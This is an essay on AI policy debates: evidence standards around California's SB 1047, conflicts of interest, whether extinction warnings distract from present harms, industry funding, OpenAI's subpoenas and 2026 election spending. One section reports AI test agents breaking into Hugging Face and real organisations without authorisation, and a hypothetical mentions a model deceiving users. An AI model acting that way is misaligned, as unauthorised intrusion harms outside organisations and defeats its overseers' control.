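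Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For a food company, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the evidence.

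A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a new model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Banning a harmless model causes a loss of 1 unit, and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 10. A compulsory test adds a loss of 0.1 units, catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones.

| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Release the model untested | 0.50 |
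| Ban it | 0.95 |
| Test it, and ban it only if the test finds danger | 0.30 |

The evidence here is too weak to justify a ban, as Bommasani and his co-authors would insist, but it easily justifies a test. If the test can't tell dangerous models from harmless ones, however, it only adds cost, and the best policy is to release the model untested. So Lofgren's doubt about the tests damages Casper and colleagues' argument more than her complaint that nobody has died. They can answer that researchers will improve the tests only by running them, but that is a clearer reason for government research than for holding companies liable when they fail a bad test.

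They list 15 process measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting on risk assessments, independent evaluation, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute that studied AI safety.

Newsom's objection to cost thresholds is weaker against rules like these. A bad threshold in a ban would outlaw harmless models, but in a reporting rule it only makes some companies file unnecessary reports. Casper and colleagues call that downside "practically negligible", which slightly understates it. They quote legal advice warning company staff not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may use the document in court. A firm that has to write such reports may therefore keep them as vague as it can. They propose letting courts compare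 a company's documents with those of its competitors, so that vagueness also becomes a legal risk.

SB 1047's duty to test was mostly a process rule, while its duty to prevent catastrophic harm, with liability for failing, was closer to a substantive one. Much of the opposition was to the liability. Lofgren, for example, feared that developers would stop sharing their models openly if they were liable for what other people did with them, but she supported the bill's whistleblower protections.

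### Three quotations and five affiliations

Casper and colleagues compare the call for evidence with the tobacco and oil industries' campaigns. They print three unattributed quotations asking for more evidence and invite readers to guess who wrote them. The sources are a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a physicist arguing against climate action in 1990, and Lofgren and other members of Congress writing about SB 1047. The quotations sound alike, but any honest statement that the evidence for a hazard is thin would sound like them too, even a correct one. To tell whether such a statement is manufactured doubt, we have to look at the evidence available at the time. The evidence against smoking was overwhelming by 1965, while the evidence about weapons made with AI was not overwhelming in 2024. Casper and colleagues do warn readers against treating everyone who asks for evidence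 as one group.

Casper and colleagues also call it a red flag that the 2024 article by Bommasani and his co-authors left out possible conflicts of interest. The article listed only universities and research institutes as affiliations, but according to Casper and colleagues, five of the 17 co-authors also had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had each co-founded at least one company.

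In October 2024 a note appeared on the article's website that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving only their personal views. This was a poor answer, because readers could learn from it that conflicts existed but not whose they were or with which companies. By July 2025 members of the group were naming such ties when they published on AI policy. Li listed World Labs, and Stoica listed Databricks and Anyscale. That is the right practice, and the group could easily have followed it in 2024.

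The omission doesn't weaken the argument for a high threshold. The article's call for more transparency from companies its authors had helped to found also counts against the suggestion of delay. Still, a reader who learned of the affiliations would have good reason to ask what "highly committal" was meant to exclude.

### The California report

After the veto, the debate moved closer to Casper and colleagues' position. Newsom had asked Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to advise the state. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, with Bommasani as one of two lead writers (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill, but it argued that evidence includes prediction, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm. It gave the example that people can reliably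 predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

One of their historical comparisons was with tobacco. American cigarette packets carried no warning until 1966, and then only a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Companies fought stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota.

The energy example shows why prediction can count as evidence. In 1968, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute that carbon dioxide in the air could realistically rise 25 per cent by 2000, and described melting ice caps and rising seas as possible results. ExxonMobil's scientists later projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy. Anyone who accepted only observed damage as evidence would have had to ignore these predictions, although they were among the best evidence available.

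Bommasani and his co-authors explicitly declined to say that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. They also chose mostly cases in which the warning was right. Anyone who picks hazards that turned out badly will conclude that people should have acted sooner, so these cases can't tell us how often an early warning about a new technology is correct. They do support the narrower conclusion that independent scientists would have benefited from seeing the tobacco companies' own research, even if it had shown that cigarettes were safe. The main recommendations were therefore transparency, independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm, all of which Casper and colleagues had wanted.

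The evidence about AI had also changed since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. One of its models had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. In May Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. These are the companies' own statements about capability, and a high score in virology doesn't show how many novices would succeed in a laboratory. But Anthropic had acted on much less evidence than the industry coalition wanted the state to require, and had put the burden of proof on its own product.

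### Who supplies the evidence

Companies hold much of the information that regulators would need, so one might expect them to supply a lot of it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked what people cite when American federal agencies ask for comments on AI. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information, and kept 2,664 after dropping duplicates and comments shorter than two pages. They used a language model to pick out the citations. It found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citations in comments that people had marked by hand.

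The table gives the estimated number of citations in a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations |
|---|---|
| University | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Individual | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and businesses relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts deeply with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and they describe those calls as a potential delaying tactic. They are right that a company shouldn't ask others for rigorous evidence and offer little itself. But they didn't check whether the companies that cited least were the ones demanding evidence, and trade associations may cite some of the research on their members' behalf.

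A citation is also only a rough measure of evidence. A developer that describes its own unpublished test results may tell an agency more than a professor who cites 20 papers. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how commenters used their citations or whether regulators considered them. The count also largely leaves out the people most likely to suffer from a bad decision. Of the 10,452 comments the team dropped for being too short, at least 8,327 came from individuals, such as artists who say they have lost work to AI. These comments contain few references, but an agency that wants to know who bears the losses should read them.

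Tran and colleagues found little sign in the comments that companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, which some scholars had worried might give companies control over rules. Companies can also influence officials through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, however. The study also found that just 38 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of all the citations in which organisations cited their own work. Those 38 included civil society groups, universities and trade associations as well as businesses.

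### What "no evidence" can mean after 2026

Opponents of SB 1047 could truthfully say in 2024 that nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties. That was still true in the summer of 2026, but it was no longer true that AI systems got out of hand only in thought experiments. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI was testing took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

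Nobody died, and these incidents don't show that people will lose control of AI for good. The more surprising the incidents would be if a sceptic were right, the more they should change her mind. Suppose she had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 5 per cent. If she thinks such incidents are twice as likely if that danger is real as if it isn't, she should raise her estimate to about 10 per cent. If she thinks they are four times as likely, she should raise it to about 17 per cent. She can argue for the lower figure because the agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, and people had set up some of those tests badly. A warner can answer that nobody had authorised the agents to attack those targets, and that people will keep making mistakes when they set up tests.

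The timing of the disclosures may matter more than the probabilities. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July went back to April. So for more than three months, a sceptic could have said in good faith that nothing like this had ever happened, and been wrong. "No evidence" can mean that people looked carefully and found nothing, that nobody looked, or that those who know haven't said. After 2026, anyone who uses the phrase about AI agents should say which they mean. The incidents also make a better case for compulsory incident reports than Bing Chat did.

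### The four conditions applied to a sceptic

Casper and colleagues compare AI with tobacco mainly by how the arguments sound. Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions are more precise, and concern consequences, research standards, whom the research protects and who bears the risk. The application of these conditions to AI is this report's own.

Suppose independent experts conclude that a new model could help novices make a biological weapon. Researchers paid by the developer then dispute this, citing a test that gave the model little time and none of the tools a real user would have. If the developer's researchers are wrong, many people could die, so the first condition, severe consequences, is met.

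The second condition requires that the research violate an established standard. The developer's test resembles the industry studies that used insensitive rats. But toxicologists had agreed on how to choose their animals, whereas the California report describes methods for evaluating AI as new and improvised, with no common standards, so the developer can say it broke no rule. This gap is serious because a young field has few standards to violate, and its products are the ones we know least about. Miller's requirement of a workable threshold handles this case better. The test would fail that requirement if the researchers knew in advance that it was very unlikely to find anything.

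The third condition would hold if the test made false alarms less likely at the cost of missing real dangers, as this one does.

But most of the sceptics in the dispute over SB 1047 don't meet the conditions. Lofgren and the industry coalition wrote letters, and the second condition covers only research. Bommasani and his co-authors broke a standard by leaving out their affiliations, but that standard concerns disclosure and doesn't change the chance of missing a hazard. They also asked for transparency rules that would cost developers money, so they don't seem intolerant of producer risks. Someone may still think they set the threshold too high, but their dissent from the case for SB 1047 wasn't inappropriate by this test.

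### Who bears the risk if everyone might die

The fourth condition is that the two kinds of risk fall largely on different parties. It holds if a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, because a false alarm reduces the developer's sales while a missed hazard harms the patients. But some people who warn about AI fear that it will kill everyone, including the developers and their children, and in that case the condition doesn't hold.

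This makes AI less unusual than it seems. The executives who sold leaded petrol breathed the same street air as everybody else, and many tobacco executives smoked. Sharing a risk gives people a reason to take it seriously, but it doesn't mean they share it fairly. If a company with 5,000 employees caused the deaths of eight billion people, its staff would be fewer than one in a million of the dead, so by numbers alone almost all the harm would still fall on others.

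The gains are also divided differently. Suppose a founder and a farmer each face a 2 per cent chance of dying because of the founder's product. The founder may become one of the richest people in the world, while the farmer may get a better weather forecast. The founder could reasonably accept that gamble for himself and the farmer could reasonably refuse it, but only the founder gets to choose. Company law also limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, so if a company worth $100 billion does $1 trillion of damage, at least nine-tenths of the loss falls on somebody else.

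Competition further weakens the founder's reason for caution. Suppose other companies' work already creates a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe, and his work raises it to 10 per cent. If he stops, he gives up his entire profit and still faces nine-tenths of the danger. Even a founder who fears for his life may therefore carry on. So the fourth condition largely holds for catastrophic risk, even though producers are among the potential victims.

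The argument is weaker for false alarms, because they also harm the public. If AI would speed up medical research, a mistaken pause would cause some patients to die. A restriction could help some workers and hurt others, since it could protect an illustrator's job but deprive a nurse of a tool that saves her two hours a day. Lofgren also worried about small companies that build on models they could never afford to develop. These companies are producers, but they aren't the ones that would profit most from a missed hazard.

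The patients' claim is strong, and it can be roughly quantified. Suppose a one-year pause would cause 100,000 deaths by delaying treatments. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the pause would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. If it would cause ten million deaths, it would have to cut the chance by more than 1 in 800. Warners will find these figures encouraging, but the figures assume that a pause reduces the danger. A pause might instead hand the lead to a less careful developer, in which case the patients would die without making anyone safer.

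### The four conditions applied to a warner

Suppose most experts have judged a model safe enough to release, and a safety researcher disputes this. He reports that the model tried to deceive its users, but leaves out that he had instructed it to reach its goal at any cost. His research breaks an ordinary standard of honest reporting. If officials believe him and block a model that would have sped up cancer research, the consequences could be severe, including for patients who had no say in his study.

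| Condition | The sceptic's flawed test | The warner's flawed test |
|---|---|---|
| Severe consequences if wrong | Yes | Possibly, if the model would have saved lives |
| Violates an established standard | Unclear, because there are few standards for such tests | Yes |
| Avoids producer risks at the public's expense | Yes | No |
| Risks fall largely on different parties | Mostly | Partly |

Like Wakefield in the vaccine debate, he still does not meet the conditions, because his research increases the risk to producers. That does not settle whether his dissent is appropriate, so someone who used the conditions as a complete test in the AI debate would investigate only the sceptics.

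The third condition would be fairer if it covered any research that hides one kind of error and leaves other people to bear the harm. It would then cover both the developer's weak test, which hides missed hazards that harm the public, and the safety researcher's report, which hides a false alarm that harms patients and small companies as well as the developer. It would also cover a large company that exaggerates the danger of a rival's freely available model. The original wording does not cover such a company, because the product it calls dangerous belongs to somebody else.

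## From 2023: funding and motive as grounds for dismissing people in the AI debate

Since 2023 many critics have said that AI companies are passing off business interests as safety warnings when they warn of catastrophe. A large company would be doing this if it exaggerated the danger of a rival's free model. Others accuse the same companies of paying people to say that AI is safe. Both the warnings and the reassurances have real money behind them, but people often bring up the money instead of checking whether the claims are true.

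### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In June 2023, a few weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. They called such talk "fearmongering", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, and wanted serious discussion of actual risks instead. The charge is strongest when made on behalf of people already suffering from deepfake pornography and biased decisions, because legislators and journalists have limited time, and discussing superintelligence takes time away from those people.

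Timnit Gebru has made the distraction charge, and so did Nick Clegg when he was Meta's president of global affairs. Meta was giving away its most capable models at the time, and rules against catastrophic misuse might have stopped it from doing so. The charge can therefore serve a company's interests too, but that is no reason to think it false.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the charge as an argument with two premises. One is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

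1. It increases hype and investment.
2. Technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation.
3. Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Politicians write bills about future AI.

The other premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

For each effect, Swoboda and his co-authors ask whether it happened, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. Politicians did not neglect present harms either. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. The co-authors conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, though they concede that some trade-offs are real. For example,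 removing biased text from training data might do little to stop a system from escaping control.

This is a good answer for California but a weaker one for Britain's November 2023 AI summit, which they agree emphasised existential risk. They reply that climate summits also concentrate on warming rather than habitat loss.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Each participant read either five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or no headlines. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, participants also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

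The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction charge is right, the same headlines should lower people's ratings of present harms. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the group that read nothing.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
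| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would make three or four of them look significant. Only one of the six changes supports the distraction charge, and it just missed the threshold. The third study, which was larger, didn't find that change again. The paper's title is therefore a little too firm, but the results count against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias.

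Critics can answer that public attention differs from policy attention, because a survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a committee with time for ten hearings has to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions that the experiments leave open.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) points out that a European Commission document from 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the companies' statement on extinction and praised the voluntary rules they had accepted in the United States. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

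That order of events fits the distraction charge, but officials gave other reasons for weakening the law. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles, most of them published around AI summits and the negotiations over the AI Act, and found 11 narratives that companies and governments used to justify industry influence. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. None of the 11 was a warning of catastrophe. If warnings of extinction were the excuse for deregulation, they should have appeared on that list, although the researchers may not have thought of a warning as an argument against rules.

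The charge that warnings about AI killing everyone distract from problems such as deepfakes is about priorities. Even if it is right, it does not show that the danger is small. If AI did have a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, someone giving those warnings could just as well call deepfakes the distraction.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Kayser-Bril, who works for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy. The cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953 asked for more evidence of harm, whereas AI executives talk about harms that haven't happened yet, which makes present ones seem small and suggests that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them. He notes that in March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and that none of them paused.

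Their failure to pause is evidence of inconsistency but only weak evidence of a plan. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed that letter, and anyone who stopped alone would have fallen behind. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked. His case rests mostly on who benefited, not on memos like those from the cigarette companies.

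A more careful version of the charge is about safety work instead of warnings. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that companies use safety techniques to keep regulation voluntary. Companies say their tests are rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, so that the public can rely on their promises to act on the results. But they also call the science of testing "nascent" and say it is too early for detailed laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the second argument about SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI had said something similar to the US government in 2023.

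The two statements are in tension. If a test is good enough to justify releasing a model, it is hard to see why it isn't good enough for a law to require. A company could reply that it is willing to use an imperfect test as a precaution but not to be sued over the result. That is a reason to oppose liability, but not to oppose rules that require companies to follow certain procedures. Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety techniques fail, and their argument doesn't depend on whether executives believe their own warnings.

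Another version is that warnings help large companies to shut out small ones. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described the alliances behind such rules as "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups wanted to ban shops from selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because a ban would send customers to them. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI and described some company heads as the bootleggers. But the bootleggers' profits don't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. SB 1047 would also have burdened the leading companies more than most small firms, because of its cost threshold.

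Companies that warn about their own products clearly do not fit the tobacco pattern. In law and in ordinary life, we tend to believe people who say things that hurt their own interests. Whether this applies to an AI company depends on whether warnings hurt its business. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous. If warnings lose sales, a company might warn about 40 per cent of its dangerous models and only 2 per cent of its harmless ones. A model it warned about would then have an 83 per cent chance of being dangerous. But if warnings impress investors, the company might warn about every dangerous model and half the harmless ones, and the chance would be only 33 per cent.

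The tobacco comparison is a poor argument for the charge because producers are themselves warning us about AI, but that doesn't refute it. Even if the charge were true, the warnings wouldn't be worthless, since 33 per cent is more than one in five.

There are some signs that warnings about AI hurt the industry. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, an exit poll in November 2026 found that two-thirds of American voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, although data centres and hacking had also turned people against the industry. Warnings of extinction may not be an effective way to get attention either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that nearby harms such as job losses raised more concern. OpenAI's old exit agreements are also hard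 to reconcile with the theory that the warnings are marketing, because a company that wanted people to hear about the dangers would be unlikely to pay its former staff to keep quiet.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

The charge of self-interest came up again on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators regardless of what others did. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the promise, and Musk posted that Amodei was right.

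Critics on X said that people who warned about AI were trying to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. They had a point about coordination, because if the leading companies agree to slow down together, each saves money and keeps its place. This is why agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law. But Musk supported a joint slowdown even though his company was behind the leaders and had more reason to object.

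Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the evaluators, who would take up Anthropic's time, might find something embarrassing and would not hold back any competitor. It therefore makes little sense to accept or reject the whole essay because of who wrote it. A reader can welcome the evaluators and still insist that a government, not the companies, should set the pace.

### Are people paid to reassure us?

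The third charge is against people who play down the danger. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made the best-known version in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that a company's research funding improves its image, influences what universities do and which questions scientists ask, and helps it find academics who are already sympathetic. At four leading universities, more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

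Birhane and colleagues add that the companies already control much of the data and computing power that researchers need, and also sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the one where Birhane's team presented this study. Press coverage also favours the companies. In one count of New York Times reporting on AI, 67 per cent of the quotations came from technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society groups. Reporters tended to call the industry's people "experts" and the others "sceptics". Someone outside the industry can therefore be labelled a dissenter even if most researchers agree with them.

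The new part of the study is a list of 27 ways companies can capture regulation, or bend it to serve themselves instead of the public. These methods include lobbying, hiring former officials, retaliating against whistleblowers and playing down risks. Birhane and her co-authors found 249 instances in the 100 articles they examined.

Those numbers need careful reading, partly because they depend heavily on the choice of articles. The researchers drew 25 from a collection they had made while discussing capture and the other 75 from a systematic search of Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and only 3 per cent of the second. Two people read each article separately. They agreed completely on 21 articles, partly on 44 and not at all on 35, then settled their differences by discussion. One of the 27 mechanisms, "playing victim", means complaining in public about unfair rules,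 which would include a company with a justified complaint.

The study shows how often companies and officials argue that regulation holds back innovation, but Birhane and colleagues say it can't show whether these arguments changed any law. It also doesn't show that money motivates what any particular sceptic says.

Industry money goes to both sides, which is the main difficulty with the charge. Yew and Judge report that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI helped pay for a fund that gives grants for AI safety research. If half the sceptical professors and half the worried ones have taken money from technology companies, the money can't explain why they disagree. It might explain why both groups neglect some questions. A professor who depends on a company's computers may avoid asking whether the company should exist in its present form, whatever she thinks about extinction. Employment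 can also affect what people say without affecting what they believe. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the industry freely.

The charge is more convincing against lobbyists, who are paid to argue for their clients, but a lobbyist who names the client isn't deceiving anyone.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming a more ordinary business. Its lawyers sent subpoenas, or legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofit groups, most of which had criticised its plans. One was Encode, which had worked on California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer there, said that a sheriff's deputy brought the papers to his home during dinner, and that OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

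Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that the company wanted to know who was paying for such groups and whether Musk was involved. Encode said Musk didn't fund it. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, also received a subpoena. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that he had no money from Musk, but that it had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company.

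OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was secretly paying its critics, since he owned a competitor. He had openly given money to one of the groups, the Future of Life Institute, years before. But a group can answer a question about its donors in one page. Its messages about a state safety law have little to do with who paid for Musk's lawsuit, and people who fear that a company may read their messages will stop sending them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said he might be risking his career by doing so.

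OpenAI's demands were also much more expensive for the critics than for the company, because a group with a handful of employees has to hire a lawyer even if it has nothing to hide.

### The election campaigns of 2026

Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light national rules for AI, began in August 2025. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its main donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first big target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety law. He lost his primary in June 2026.

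People who favour stricter rules had their own network, Public First. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that one Public First committee raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The table uses NDTV Profit's figures from just after the November election, when two of the races Leading the Future had entered were still undecided.

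| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light national regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, but by these figures the group that supported him spent nearly twice as much as the group that opposed him, so it is hard to say that money decided the race. The success rates are also weak evidence of money's influence, because Leading the Future mostly chose candidates in safe seats, and many of them had no record on AI. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an analysis of election records by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races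 in the general election.

Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of technology companies, told *WIRED* that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of regulating AI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. It may have intimidated some of them, but election results couldn't show this, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no record. In public, the threat seems to have failed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes many Democrats who won while attacking the industry. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. Brockman had already cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

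An election campaign is a much fairer way to oppose someone than a subpoena or a dismissal, because the other side can answer and the voters decide. Its main fault is secrecy. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm can run advertisements about AI without naming its donors, and HR NEWS says the groups on the other side have a transparency problem too.

Brockman's donations also make the accusations about OpenAI harder to judge. In 2026 Brockman, the company's president, was paying for a campaign against strict regulation, while Altman, its chief executive, was agreeing that frontier AI development needed to be paced. Critics can therefore cite Altman as evidence that OpenAI exaggerates the danger, or Brockman as evidence that it pays to have the danger played down.

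### The backlash of September 2026

Johnston also wrote the most detailed account of the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He collected more than 10,000 posts from X and, with the help of AI tools, sorted those of several dozen accounts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, which tests AI models and might supply the kind of evaluator that Amodei wanted. All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned.

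Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or groups with a stake in the matter, including Leading the Future, Andreessen's investment firm and the White House. President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Johnston concludes that people tied to the industry and the government did much to create and spread the attacks, which accused people who warned about AI of running a paid campaign.

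He is a party to this dispute because he campaigns for tougher oversight and OpenAI subpoenaed him. His evidence shows who posted and when, and anyone can check whether those accounts have ties to the industry, but this supports only part of his conclusion because it doesn't show that they coordinated. A resignation that millions of people read about would produce a burst of angry posts even if the writers had never spoken to each other. To show coordination, he would need evidence of shared drafts, payments or instructions. He also chose accounts because they were attacking AI safety, so we can't tell how they compare with accounts promoting it. He does report that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and that a few were left-wing critics who consider the warnings hype.

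He also accepts that well-funded groups promote the warnings. Apart from Public First's backers, the main donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives through Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Both were early investors in Anthropic. A critic can fairly ask whether the groups they support go easy on Anthropic. But a real slowdown would probably have reduced the value of the two donors' shares, so it would be strange to explain the groups' support for one by those investments.

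### What a funding disclosure can show

Funding disclosures are most useful for counting independent voices. If ten organisations sign a letter and eight of them depend on grants from the same donor, the letter represents closer to three independent opinions than ten. This applies equally to groups that warn about AI and think tanks that offer reassurance. Disclosures can also help readers decide where to look for mistakes, which are likely to be in the choice of tests in a company's study of its own model and in the choice of examples in a campaign group's report.

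A list of funders can't show whether the money came before the opinion. Donors look for people who already agree with them, so a worried researcher with a grant from a worried donor may have held the same views before she received it. A change in someone's published views soon after a payment would be more informative, but the list doesn't include that.

A disclosure is useless if every possible statement would count as self-interested. Suppose a critic says that Anthropic warns about its models to impress investors, but would have said it was trying to please customers if it had called them safe. The company's interests then predict both statements equally well, so pointing them out gives no reason to believe or disbelieve either. Anyone who accuses the company of self-interest should be able to name something it could say or do that would count against the accusation, such as paying for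 evaluators it can't control.

The same rule applies to the critics. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the philosophical reply to the distraction charge, works for the Future of Life Institute. Birhane's laboratory receives money from the MacArthur Foundation and from funders connected with Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Both papers disclose these ties, Uuk's on its first page and Birhane's at the end. A reader who knows about them might check Uuk's examples more carefully and ask Birhane's team why 25 of the articles came from their own collection. But Uuk's employer doesn't change the fact that Newsom signed the deepfake bills.
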